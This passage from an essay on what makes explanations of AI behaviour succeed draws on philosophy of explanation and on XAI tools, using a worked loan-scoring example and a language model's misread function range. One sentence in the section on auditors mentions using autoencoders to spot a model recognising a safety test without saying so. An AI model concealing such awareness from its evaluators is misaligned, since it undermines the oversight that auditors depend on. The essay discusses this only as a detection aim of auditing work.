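# What makes an explanation of an AI system's behaviour successful for its audience

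## Who explains what to whom

To explain an AI system is to tell someone why it behaves as it does, for instance why a bank's scoring program turned down an applicant, or why a chatbot gave a wrong answer about a piece of code. People need such explanations because engineers don't write the behaviour of most modern AI systems line by line. They train a model, using a procedure that adjusts a large set of unlabelled numbers until the outputs fit a body of examples. In a neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. Christoph Molnar writes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that people have no chance of following them all from input to output. Researchers in explainable AI, or XAI, look for shorter explanations that a person can use.

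A short account can be accurate and still explain nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, most philosophical models of explanation allow for this. Its example is a bird guidebook, where the entry for a species may be correct in every detail but doesn't help a biologist who wants to know how the bird came to look or behave that way. A false account can also convince people.

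Twentieth-century philosophers of science mostly tried to define a real explanation by its logical form or the causes it cites. In another tradition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* connects with ordinary language philosophy, philosophers start from how people explain things to one another and ask whether an explanation answers the question and helps the person who asked. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, applied ideas from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to AI. He complained that most builders of explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although the people who know a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

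### The terms, and two cases

The explanandum is the fact or behaviour that someone wants explained. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 paper shaped the modern debate, used the word strictly for the sentence that describes the phenomenon, but for most purposes the difference doesn't matter. The explainer gives the explanation, the explainee receives it, and the explainees together make up the audience. Miller had human explainees in mind, but in recent experiments the explainee is often another language model, which has to read the explanation and then use it.

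Whether a fact puzzles the explainee depends on their background assumptions, which are what they take for granted before hearing the explanation. Shahvisi (2021), in *Resisting Wrongful Explanations*, says that people ask for an explanation when something seems surprising given what they already assume. The same fact can therefore lead one person but not another to ask for an explanation.

A user asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contains a function called randomNum(max, min), whose body is `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. `Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. Despite its name, the parameter "max" sets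 the number of possible values rather than the maximum, and "min" shifts them all upwards.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that a model misstated a range in 26 of 30 responses to the same prompt. They found the error while screening answers to prompts drawn mostly from real conversations. When the parameters in the script were renamed `a` and `b`, with nothing else changed, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses. They suggest that the model relies too much on parameter names. Other names that suggest a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, also cause the error, while neutral names such as `multiplier` and `offset` suppress it. They trust the measured rates more than their one-sentence explanation, because such explanations may be partly wrong or leave out an important cause.

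The other case is invented, and simple enough to do by hand. A bank scores loan applicants by the formula

score = 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands of dollars, and lends to anyone who scores 8 or more. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 50 scores 20 − 15 = 5, and the bank refuses her. She had taken for granted that a steady salary would be enough, and against that assumption the refusal is a surprise. A programmer who took for granted that the chatbot works through the arithmetic of a function before describing it would be just as surprised by "2 to 9".

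### One output, a pattern, a whole model

The question "Why did the model do that?" doesn't specify how much behaviour "that" covers. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter in an earlier edition of Molnar's book, distinguishes three questions: why a model made one prediction, why it made a group of predictions, and how the trained model makes predictions in general.

In the loan example, the single output is the score of 5. A pattern might be that the bank refuses most applicants under thirty. The formula does not include age, so reading it is not enough to explain the pattern. The reader also has to know that young applicants (let us suppose) earn less and have student debt. An explanation of the whole model would cover how the score weighs income against debt for every applicant, with an extra $1,000 of income offsetting about $1,670 of debt.

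In the chatbot case, the explanation has to cover a pattern across many responses, namely the rate of 26 in 30 and its sharp drop after the renaming. A language model picks its words partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different responses, and a single wrong range might have been bad luck. The results from this one script fall well short of supporting a claim about the whole model, such as that Gemma generally reads names instead of code.

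Narrow questions often have better answers. *Scope of Interpretability* gives the example of a model that predicts apartment prices. Overall, the predicted price may depend on floor area in a complicated way, but for one particular apartment of 100 square metres, adding or removing 10 square metres may change the price almost linearly. An explanation that is accurate for that apartment can mislead someone who applies it to an apartment of 30 square metres.

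### What people offer as explanations

Some models are simple enough for people to read directly. A designer restricts the training procedure to forms that people can follow, such as a short decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a weighted sum with few terms, so that the resulting model serves as its own explanation. The bank's score is a model of this kind. Readability declines quickly with complexity, though, and *Methods Overview* would reserve the label "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if for any. Even one weight can mislead. A model of house prices may put a negative weight on the number of rooms, which seems absurd unless the reader remembers that the weight describes adding a room while the floor area stays the same. Several readable models may also predict about equally well but describe the data differently, which makes it unclear which one to read.

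For models that nobody can read directly there are post-hoc explanations, which someone produces after training by probing the model or looking inside it.

Feature attribution, the best-known family, takes one input, the model's output for it and usually a set of reference data, and gives each part of the input a number for its share in the output. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one near the input, and Shapley values, which divide the prediction among the features by a rule meant to be fair. For a weighted sum, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the reference data. If the bank's average applicant earns 50 and owes 30, for a score of 16, our applicant's income contributes 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5 and her debt −0.3 × (50 − 30) = −6, which together bring the 16 down to her 5. If she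 is compared instead with a poorer group that earns 30 and owes 20 on average, for a score of 9, her income contributes +5 and her debt −9. Her income now counts in her favour, although neither her finances nor the formula has changed.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced the output someone preferred. For example, the applicant would have got her loan with an income of 46, or with debts of 40. Both statements are exactly true, but which one is useful to her depends on whether she is more likely to get a raise or to pay off ten thousand dollars. The renaming experiment on Gemma also supports a counterfactual, but only about how often the error occurs, because the error still appeared once under the neutral names.

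In a self-explanation, the model explains its own behaviour. Given the conversation so far and a further question, such as why it gave the range as 2 to 9, it produces an answer in words. Karvonen and colleagues use the term only for this task and do not imply that the model introspects to perform it. A chatbot can produce a fluent reason for almost anything it has written, so others have to check whether the reason is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the output.

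A language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, processes them through many layers, and turns the result back into words. Activation-reading tools examine the numbers in the middle, called activations. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, turns an activation into a short list of features, each with a strength. The features come from a dictionary that the autoencoder learned in training, and people or programs then label each feature by looking at the text on which it is active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the labelling is slow and is the less reliable part of the process. The reader gets a set of topics, such as "code" or "upper limits", with no sentence connecting them.

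An activation oracle takes in activations together with a question in plain English, and puts out an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by further training of a copy of the model under study. The question goes in as ordinary text with a few placeholder words in front of it, and at each placeholder the method adds an activation v to the oracle's own internal state h, rescaled so that both have the same length:

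h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The oracle learned from about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and exercises in using a passage's activations to guess the words just before or after it. In the worked example, the suspect model had learned to help a user guess the word "tree" without ever writing it. Asked about activations from that model, the oracle named both the game and the word. Oracles also invent things and give vague answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to reduce these problems and raises the subtler concern that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, in which case a reader of the transcript could have done as well.

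A natural-language autoencoder describes a single activation in English without being asked a question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two copies of the model that train together: one turns the activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The text scores better the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. During training, the explanation's audience is therefore a program that uses it only to recover numbers, whereas people read it to understand the model. The descriptions sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the conversation, such as a phrase about a white jacket, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and independent confirmation before fully trusting a finding. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by extending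 the method. They also tested the tools on auditing tasks at different stages of training. Every score rose early on, but long training could lower some of them, which is some evidence that text good for rebuilding activations is not necessarily good for finding out what a model is doing.

### Three audiences

Auditors examine a model for faults, often before its release. They may be the developer's own staff, outside experts, or programs used by either. Auditors often don't know in advance which behaviour they will need explained, because they are looking for behaviour that nobody has noticed or that the model does not reveal when asked. Anthropic, for example, has used its autoencoders to look for signs that a model has identified a safety test as a test without stating this in its output. Auditors also want explanations that apply beyond a single case. If an auditor learns that Gemma misreads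 randomNum because of the function's parameter names, she will want to know which other functions it misreads.

Users who receive advice must decide whether to accept it. The programmer with the animation script has to accept "2 to 9" or work out the range himself. A loan officer who sees the bank's score and can overrule it faces the same choice. If the explanation shows her that the score includes a debt the applicant repaid last month, she can set the recommendation aside. Both users need to judge whether the advice is good in this particular case, but they don't need a theory of the model. An explanation that merely makes them more confident could do harm.

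People affected by a decision often had no say in the use of the system. The applicant may want to know whether the bank had her figures right, whether it treated her as it treats others, and what she could do before applying again. Some kinds of explanation answer such questions better than others. *Methods Overview* rates counterfactual explanations as useful for justifying a single prediction because they report what the model itself would output. It is warier of attribution methods where the stakes are high, because they add another model, or at least a complex estimate, on top of the model being explained. The bank's formula is simple enough to avoid that problem, but "debt: −6" still doesn't tell the applicant how much debt she would have to repay to be approved.

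One person can belong to more than one of these audiences, and a single explanation often has to serve all of them. The bank could print its formula on the refusal letter. The formula is complete and exact, and an auditor could test it on ten thousand applicants, but the woman who receives the letter may still not see why a steady salary was not enough. The programmer may accept the explanation about parameter names and still trust the next range the chatbot gives him. Judging whether either explanation succeeded requires a standard for success.

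## Why-questions and what they contrast

Hempel defined a successful explanation without reference to its audience, as an argument whose conclusion describes what is being explained and whose premises include at least one law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* credits him with the most detailed and influential version of this view. The conclusion must follow with certainty from laws and particular conditions or, if the laws are statistical, be highly probable given the premises. Anyone who had known the premises beforehand would therefore have expected what happened. Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, notes that science textbooks often come very close to this form, for example when they prove that a projectile on flat ground travels furthest if launched at 45 degrees.

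The bank's refusal letter does well by this standard if the scoring formula can be treated as a law, because the formula, the cut-off of 8, an income of 40 and a debt of 50 together entail the refusal. The standard doesn't require the letter to improve the applicant's understanding.

The standard also lets in arguments that don't explain their conclusions. The length l of a tower's shadow depends on the tower's height h and the sun's elevation α:

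l = h / tan α.

When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 175-foot tower casts a shadow about 303 feet long. The tower's height, the sun's position and the laws of optics explain the shadow's length. One can use the same laws to derive the tower's height from its shadow and the sun's position with equal certainty, but hardly anyone would say that the tower is 175 feet high because of its shadow. Kitcher credits the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger with pressing this problem of asymmetry in the early 1960s. Hempel's conditions for explanation also allow irrelevant premises. If a magician casts a spell on table salt and the salt then dissolves in water, as all salt under that spell does, his conditions allow the spell to explain why the salt dissolved.

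### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, credits Bromberger and Bas van Fraassen with the idea that an explanation answers a why-question. In Bromberger's theory, the answer gives a general rule and its exceptions, and shows that the case is one of the exceptions. For example, "Grünbaum" has an umlaut in English because English words have none, except those borrowed from a language that spells them with one, and this name came from German. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, thought that Bromberger needed such special rules only because he had overlooked the unspoken "rather than" in why-questions.

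Kitcher illustrates the unspoken contrast in a why-question with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocers, but the priest presumably wanted to know why he robbed anyone at all.

Van Fraassen represents a why-question as a triple:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

P is the topic, the proposition whose truth the questioner wants explained (the explanandum). X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P itself. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact would count as an answer. Someone who asks why the blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that it carries oxygen to the tissues. If the question is why an electrical conductor has warped, the questioner may want to know which events led to the warping or, if those are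 well known, which standing conditions, such as a strong magnetic field, allowed those events to warp it. For the loan applicant, P is "the bank refused her", X could consist of P and "the bank approved her", and R could admit only the facts on her application that lowered her score.

A direct answer to a why-question has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Van Fraassen takes "because" to signal only that A is relevant in the way the question calls for. Every why-question therefore presupposes that P is true, that everything else in X is false, and that at least one true proposition is relevant to P and X in that way. The question arises in a conversation if the theories and factual claims that the participants accept imply the first two presuppositions and don't rule out the third. It can therefore arise among people who are wrong about the facts.

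Several answers to one question may be relevant and true, and van Fraassen offers three tests for comparing them, though he is less confident in these than in the rest of his theory. One test is how probable the answer A is, given the background knowledge K. Another is how far A favours the topic P over its rivals. This test has to leave out the knowledge that P happened, because that would make P certain already and no answer could favour it further. The context determines which part of K to keep, and van Fraassen admits that he can't say much about the choice. An answer may favour the topic while making it less likely. If ten outcomes each had a 10 per cent chance, A might lower the topic's chance to 9 per cent and spread the other 91 per cent over so many alternatives that none has more than a tenth of one per cent.

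The remaining test compares A with the other available answers, partly by checking whether one of them makes A redundant. In van Fraassen's example, a university admits women at a lower rate than men because women tend to apply to the more selective departments, though each department admits both at about the same rate. "Because she is a woman" seems to explain Janet's rejection until we learn that she applied to the history department. Given her department, her sex makes no further difference. Similarly, if we know a loan applicant's income and debt, her youth adds nothing to the explanation of why she was refused.

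### The tower and the shadow

To deal with the asymmetry, van Fraassen tells a story in which the shadow explains the tower. A guest complains that a tower's shadow spoils tea on the terrace, and asks why it must be so long. His host, an old Chevalier, says he built the tower in 1930 where an ancestor had first greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. The tower's height, the sun and the laws of optics then determine the shadow's length. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, sums up the moral as being that the asymmetry comes from a relevance relation that the context supplies,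 so a change of context can sometimes reverse it.

Kitcher thinks the story doesn't answer Hempel's critics, who wanted to know why deriving the tower's height from the shadow, the sun and the laws of optics alone fails to explain that height. In the maid's version, the height follows from the Chevalier's plan, which came before the tower, and from the builders' success in carrying it out. Mentioning the shadow just tells the guest about the plan. Cani defends van Fraassen on most points but concedes this one. The story does show that two people can ask the same question about the same tower and want different kinds of answer.

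### If anything may be relevant

On van Fraassen's theory, a change of context can make a shadow explain a tower, and it's hard to see what the theory would rule out. Kitcher and Salmon (1987) argued in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* that it lets almost anything explain almost anything. Kitcher later restated the argument, which takes only a few steps.

1. Take any two truths. Let A be that the Rhône flows into the Mediterranean, and B that the bank refused the applicant.
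2. Let the contrast class contain B and its denial: X = {B, not-B}.
3. The theory sets no limits on R, so define it as a list with a single entry. R holds between A and the pair ⟨B, X⟩, and between nothing else.
4. Check the presuppositions. B is true, not-B is false, and there is a truth, namely A, that bears R to B and X. If the people talking know of the refusal and accept nothing that rules A out, the question arises.
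5. The question has exactly one direct answer: the bank refused her because the Rhône flows into the Mediterranean.

This answer would do poorly on van Fraassen's second test, since the course of a river doesn't favour refusal over approval. But it would still count as an explanation, though a bad one, and if it had no competitors it would be the best available.

Their other example uses a relation that people have believed in. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year, and the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. A correct description of the planets' positions would then be a relevant answer. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen had already excluded such cases. He wrote that a factor is relevant to an explanation only if it is scientifically relevant, and that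 context only selects among the scientifically relevant factors. Astrology isn't accepted science, so the right response is to reject the question. Cani gives the same defence, which also applies to the Rhône example.

The defence succeeds, I think it fair to say, only where there is accepted science to lean on.

There is plenty of accepted theory for most questions about towers and salt, but much less for questions about a new kind of AI system, so appealing to accepted theory rules out fewer fanciful connections there.

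Salmon and Kitcher wanted a firmer restriction, that relevance be a real relation of dependence, in most cases a causal one. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) applies a version of this idea to AI systems, using James Woodward's account of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if manipulating X would change Y or the probabilities of its different values. This restores the direction that Hempel's standard lacked. Making the tower ten feet taller lengthens its shadow, but when the shadow lengthens because the sun sinks, the tower's height stays the same. The account also excludes irrelevant factors, since the salt would dissolve without the spell and the bank would refuse the applicant even if the Rhône were diverted.

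A factor can help cause an outcome without helping to explain it, however. *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance (1995)* argues that the network of causal processes in Salmon's own theory contains too little to determine which factors are relevant. For instance, the current in the bank's server helped produce the refusal, but it would also have helped produce an approval. Yao, following the philosopher Carl Craver, counts a cause as relevant only if it makes a difference to the contrast in question. An explanation can also rely on a dependence that isn't causal. Räz points out that some explanations are mathematical or statistical. The bank's score, for example, depends on debt through arithmetic.

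### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". He required the two to have largely similar histories, so that the differences between them stand out. A good answer cites one of those differences. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) discusses two of Lipton's examples. A preference for contemporary plays explains why Lipton saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. If Kate and Frank both wrote good essays, the quality of Kate's explains why she rather than Frank won the prize only if hers was better.

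A foil can thus make the explainer's job easier, because whatever fact and foil share needs no explanation. Gijsbers argues that the answer also contains a contrast, so a full explanation has the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D". This accounts for why "because it is under a spell" is a poor explanation of why the hexed salt dissolves. It suggests a comparison with ordinary salt, which dissolves too. But if someone mistakes the hexed salt for silicon dioxide and wonders why it dissolves, "because it is hexed salt" is a good answer, since silicon dioxide would not have dissolved.

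Miller concludes from research on how people explain things that they always explain a fact relative to a foil, an alternative that did not occur, even when the question is just "why?". Listeners are good at inferring the foil from wording and tone. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to point out that the animal has six legs, without mentioning its wings or eyes.

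Some philosophers whom Miller cites dispute that why-questions always have a foil, because a curious person may simply want to know how a fact came about. Räz adds that when a model is simple enough, a description of the whole model answers the question without any foil. He also warns that a foil can hide what most needs explaining. A loan applicant who asks which change to her finances would have got her the loan takes the bank's formula for granted, when her real complaint may be with the choice of formula. Still, why-questions often have a foil, and an explainer who guesses the wrong one may give a true answer that doesn't address the question.

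### A baseline is a contrast

Anyone who uses feature attribution on the loan decision has to choose a foil, and often does so without noticing. Suppose this time that the refused applicant earns 40, owes 50 and scores 5. The average applicant earns 60 and owes 50, while a typical approved applicant earns 60 and owes 20. The table shows how Shapley values split the gap between the refused applicant's score and the score of each comparison, or baseline.

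| Baseline (income, debt) | Baseline score | Share of income | Share of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (60, 50) | 15 | −10 | 0 |
| Typical approved applicant (60, 20) | 24 | −10 | −9 |
| No income and no debt (0, 0) | 0 | +20 | −15 |

In every row the baseline score and the two shares add up to 5, so all three attributions are correct, but they answer different questions. She scored 5 rather than the average applicant's 15 because she earns 40 rather than 60. Her debt is the same as the average applicant's, so it plays no part in the explanation, as Lipton's condition would suggest. She scored 5 rather than 24 because she earns less and also owes more. The last row, in which her income counts strongly in her favour, does not help explain the refusal, because an applicant with a score of 0 would also have been refused.

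If an explanation reports "debt: 0" without naming the baseline, the applicant may wrongly conclude that her debts had nothing to do with the refusal, although repaying 10 of the 50 would have got her the loan. The fact about repayment answers another question: why the bank refused her rather than approving her with finances close to her own. Räz notes that "close" needs a measure of distance. If a thousand dollars of income counts the same as a thousand dollars of debt, the nearest point at which the bank approves her is an income of about 44.4 with a debt of about 47.4. If raising her income is much harder for her than repaying debt, the approval point that takes the least effort involves repaying debt alone.

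A question that compares two real people, such as "Why did the bank refuse me when it approved my neighbour?", doesn't have a contrast class in van Fraassen's sense, because both halves are true. Gijsbers treats it as two parallel questions, one about each person, which the explainer answers by applying the same generalisation to both. The applicant therefore needs to see how the bank's formula applies to her neighbour's finances as well as her own.

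### Mechanism, training and purpose

Even when the contrast is settled, people can want different kinds of answer. Miller cites Aristotle's scheme, in which a pen contains ink because someone filled it, and also because pens are for writing. In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) propose building the relevance relation into the design of explanation software. The user specifies what sort of answer would count, such as a cause, a justification or a function. The programmer then tries to write an explainer that supplies it, or to show that none is feasible. For example, a chemist might accept only a part of a molecule's structure as the reason a neural network classified the molecule as it did.

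The question of why Gemma gave the range of randomNum as 2 to 9 rather than 2 to 11 can be answered in three ways. An engineer who wants the mechanism needs to know how the parameter names affect the activations that lead to the wrong number. Someone interested in the training history might be told that a parameter called "max" was the maximum in most of the code the model learned from. Someone who asks about the designers' purposes might be told that they wanted an assistant that replies at once, without running the code. The answers about training and purpose are guesses, but all three could be true together, and none could replace the others. Knowing the designers' purposes, for example, won't help the engineer repair the error.

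Yao sorts requests for explanation in a similar way. Some people want to know how a model works internally, some want to make sense of a particular output, and others want to know how the model behaves in general or what justifies its use in a given social setting. Räz separates what a person wants explained from what the explainer may draw on to explain it. A loan applicant may care only about her own refusal, but if the weight on debt is high because the bank fitted its formula to loans made during a recession, the training history belongs in the answer.

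### Questions to reject

Some why-questions call for a correction instead of an answer, and Kitcher finds van Fraassen's account of them convincing. The standard example is paresis, a disease that strikes only a small share of people with untreated syphilis. If someone asks why John got paresis when his brothers didn't, the doctor can answer that John had syphilis. If someone asks why John got it rather than the other people with untreated syphilis, and medicine implies that nothing sets him apart from them, the doctor should say that the question has no answer. Cani offers a parallel from physics, where theory gives the probability that a uranium atom will decay but no reason why one atom decayed now rather than later.

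Questions of this kind arise easily with language models. Suppose a chatbot writes a story whose heroine is called Sarah, and the user asks why it chose Sarah rather than Anna. Changing "write a story" to "write me a story" changes the name to Anna, another trivial edit changes it back, and over many attempts the two names come up about equally often. The mechanical answer is that these exact words and this exact random draw led to "Sarah". But the user wanted to know what about the request or the story made Sarah the better choice, and nothing did. Yao, again following Woodward, prefers causes whose effects persist across a wide range of background conditions, and the effect of the word "me" is very unstable by that measure. The honest reply is that the two names were about equally likely. The user could then ask why the model picked a common name rather than a rare one, which may well have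 an answer.

A behaviour's sensitivity to wording is not enough reason to reject a question about it. Gemma's error also depended on wording, but in a regular way, since it occurred when parameter names suggested a range. The heroine's name shows no such regularity. Telling the two cases apart requires running the prompt many times, with many variations.

Other questions fail because their topic is false. A programmer who discovers that "2 to 9" is wrong may ask why the model decided to lie. Her question presupposes, roughly, that the model had the right range available and gave the wrong one in order to mislead her. The experiments with parameter names point to a mistake instead. The question still arises for her, because on van Fraassen's definition whether a question arises depends on what the questioner accepts, not on what is true. An explainer who knows about the experiments should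 still reject it and offer to explain why the model gave 2 to 9 rather than 2 to 11. An account of the model's motives would answer the question as she asked it, but would leave her more convinced that the model had lied.

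## Explanation as a change in the audience's assumptions

The programmer who asks why the chatbot lied already has a theory of its behaviour, and a true remark about parameter names will not help her much until she gives up part of that theory. Shahvisi treats this kind of change as the core of explanation. She combines van Fraassen's account of why-questions with the philosopher Peter Achinstein's account of explaining as an illocutionary act, something a speaker does in saying something, such as promising or warning. For Achinstein, the explainer intends to make a fact understandable. Shahvisi also considers the perlocutionary effect, the effect of the words on the hearer.

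On her view, a fact surprises people because their background assumptions are false or incomplete. An explanation gives them information that leads them to revise those assumptions, and it succeeds if they would have expected the fact given the revised ones.

The loan applicant had assumed that a steady salary was enough. Suppose the bank tells her that it subtracts 0.3 points for every thousand dollars of debt and lends only to applicants who score at least 8. If she replaces her old assumption with this rule, she would predict a refusal for someone who earns $40,000 and owes $50,000.

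A true explanation doesn't always produce such a revision. Achinstein called an explanation correct if its content is true, and good if it suits the explainee's knowledge and interests. Shahvisi points out that one could explain any event by citing the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature. Such an explanation is probably correct but almost never good. Telling a child that Santa ate the missing mince pie gives her an explanation that is good for her but incorrect. Whether a revision towards a false belief can count as success is a further question.

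If success depends on the explainee's assumptions, one fact may need different explanations for different people. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, imagine three housemates and a wet floor. Bob knows that the roof has a hole but slept through the rain in a windowless room. Tom came home in the rain but hasn't heard about the hole. Mary, who knows all this, tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom about the hole. Shvo and colleagues accordingly say that a statement explains a fact to someone if, once she has revised her beliefs to include the statement, she believes the fact and her beliefs are still consistent. This allows an explanation to correct the explainee's beliefs, which an older logical definition ruled out by requiring explanations to be consistent with what she already believed. However, their basic definition would also count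 "the floor is wet" as an explanation of why the floor is wet, and it doesn't account for degrees of surprise.

### Raising a probability

In 1980 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a version of the idea that does come in degrees. As Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard explain in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), he started from the explainee's beliefs and asked what would have made the explanandum less surprising to her before she learned of it. If K stands for her beliefs, E for the explanandum and K−E for her beliefs after the removal of E, then information A explains E to her only if

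P<sub>K−E</sub>(E | A) > P<sub>K−E</sub>(E).

As in van Fraassen's second test, the removal is needed because the topic would otherwise be certain from the start. To settle which other beliefs stay, Gärdenfors used the theory of belief revision, which studies how to give up a belief while changing the others as little as possible. He also required A to be new to the explainee, so that E cannot count as its own explanation.

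The chatbot's wrong range shows how the condition works. Suppose a reader of the animation script gives a probability of 0.9 to "the model traces the arithmetic" and 0.1 to "the model reads the names". For the error rates under the two hypotheses, borrow the results of the renaming experiment: 1 in 30, the rate with neutral names, for a model that traces the arithmetic, and 26 in 30 for a model that reads the names. (The first is only a stand-in, since nobody measured a model known to trace the arithmetic.) With the error removed from her beliefs, its probability is

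0.9 × 1/30 + 0.1 × 26/30 ≈ 0.03 + 0.09 ≈ 0.12.

Once she accepts that the model reads the names, the probability she gives the error rises from below one half to 26/30, or about 0.87. A colleague who has seen many such errors, and who starts by giving "reads the names" a probability of 0.9, would go from 0.78 to 0.87, so the same sentence changes his estimate much less.

The first reader has to set aside both the error and whatever she inferred from it. When she saw the answer "2 to 9", she should have raised her probability for "reads the names" from 0.1 to about 0.74, by the ordinary rule for updating on evidence. If she set aside the error but kept this conclusion, she would give the error a probability of about 0.65, and the explanation would seem to add little.

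Some philosophers have resisted any theory of explanation that refers to people's beliefs, because they feared it would make explanation subjective. Páez's *Explanation, Understanding, and Belief Revision* cites Michael Friedman's answer that a notion can involve people's thoughts and beliefs without varying arbitrarily from person to person. The two readers of the script have different beliefs, but anyone who shares the first reader's probabilities will get 0.12 and 0.87.

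Gärdenfors requires an explanation only to raise the probability of the fact, while Shahvisi's thesis, like Hempel's original theory, requires it to raise the probability enough that the explainee would have expected the fact. The weaker requirement is easier to defend, because untreated syphilis helps to explain a case of paresis even though it seldom leads to one. According to Páez, Hempel eventually gave up the claim that a statistical explanation must show that the fact was to be expected. Páez would go further and have an explanation mention some of the obstacles that might have prevented the fact but didn't. For instance, the body of randomNum was in the prompt, where the model could read it. This makes the error more surprising, but an engineer who wants to understand the error would want to know it.

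### The man and the pills

Information can also raise the probability of an outcome without explaining it. Harding and colleagues discuss Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth-control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Suppose a clerk reads a patient's file that doesn't give the patient's sex. She thinks the patient is equally likely to be a man or a woman, and that a woman has an 80 per cent chance of not becoming pregnant in the period the file covers. The probability that the patient did not become pregnant is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Now she learns that the patient takes the pill. If the pill gives a woman a 99 per cent chance of avoiding pregnancy, the probability rises to at least 0.99, whichever sex the clerk now thinks more likely. What she learned is true, but it doesn't explain the outcome, because the patient is a man and would not have become pregnant without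 the pills either.

Many facts about AI systems make their behaviour less surprising without being causes of it. Someone who learns that researchers singled out the model's answer about randomNum for study will think an error more likely, but the researchers' interest didn't cause the error. If the bank refuses most applicants under thirty, learning that an applicant is 24 makes her refusal less surprising, though the formula doesn't use her age.

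Gärdenfors later tried to add causation to his theory using only probabilities. Harding and colleagues note that theories which reduce causation to probability have since lost favour, and that most of the theories that replaced them, including Woodward's, rely on what happens when someone intervenes to change the supposed cause. By that test, the pills don't explain why the man isn't pregnant, because taking him off them would not make him pregnant.

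### Causal models in the explainee's beliefs

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept Gärdenfors's explainee and, in 2005, put causal models into her beliefs. A causal model is a list of variables with equations that fix the value of each from the values of others. To represent an intervention on a variable, one replaces its equation with a chosen value and works out the consequences. The explainee may be unsure about the equations, about the facts, or about both, so Halpern and Pearl describe her beliefs as a set of possible situations, each with its own model and its own facts. Leaving aside refinements, A then explains E to her on four conditions:

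1. E is true in every situation she considers possible.
2. In every such situation in which A is true, A is an actual cause of E.
3. No part of A would meet the second condition without the rest.
4. She considers it possible that A is false.

In simple cases, an actual cause of E is something without which E would not have happened. More careful definitions also cover cases in which either of two causes would have been enough to produce E. The pills now fail as an explanation, because the clerk considers it possible that the patient is a man, in which case the pills are not a cause.

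Harding and colleagues think the second condition rules out too much. In their example Alice comes home with a tan, and her friend Bob asks how she got it. He knows that sun in Rome would have done it, and so would a tanning salon:

tan = (in Rome and sunny there) or salon.

Five combinations of facts are consistent with Alice's tan. She answers that she has just been in Rome, which seems a good explanation, and Bob can infer from it that Rome was sunny. But in one of the five combinations, Rome was overcast and Alice went to a salon. In that case the trip didn't cause the tan, so her answer fails the second condition. Halpern and Pearl would call it a partial explanation, and the full one would mention the sun. Harding and colleagues object that the condition rules out the inference that makes the short answer useful.

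Halpern and Pearl score such answers by the probability that A would be an explanation, given that A is true. Alice was in Rome in three of the five combinations, and Rome caused the tan in two of those three, so her answer scores 2/3 if Bob finds all five equally likely. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, point out that a very improbable answer can get a perfect score. A week in the Sahara would surely have tanned Alice, so "I was in the Sahara" scores close to 1 even if Bob is almost certain she has never been there.

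The fourth condition is also a problem, including for the chatbot example. Suppose a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but he doesn't know whether either can cause a fire like this one. If the thatch caused the fire, the natural explanation is "because it had a thatched roof", which cites something he already knew. What he learns is that thatch matters. Similarly, the programmer can see the names `max` and `min` on her screen, so "because of the parameter names" cites nothing new to her. She learns that the model's answer depends on them. Halpern and Pearl's more general definition allows an explanation to include information about the causal structure, but Harding and colleagues say it still requires the cited facts to be new to the explainee.

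### A speaker and a listener

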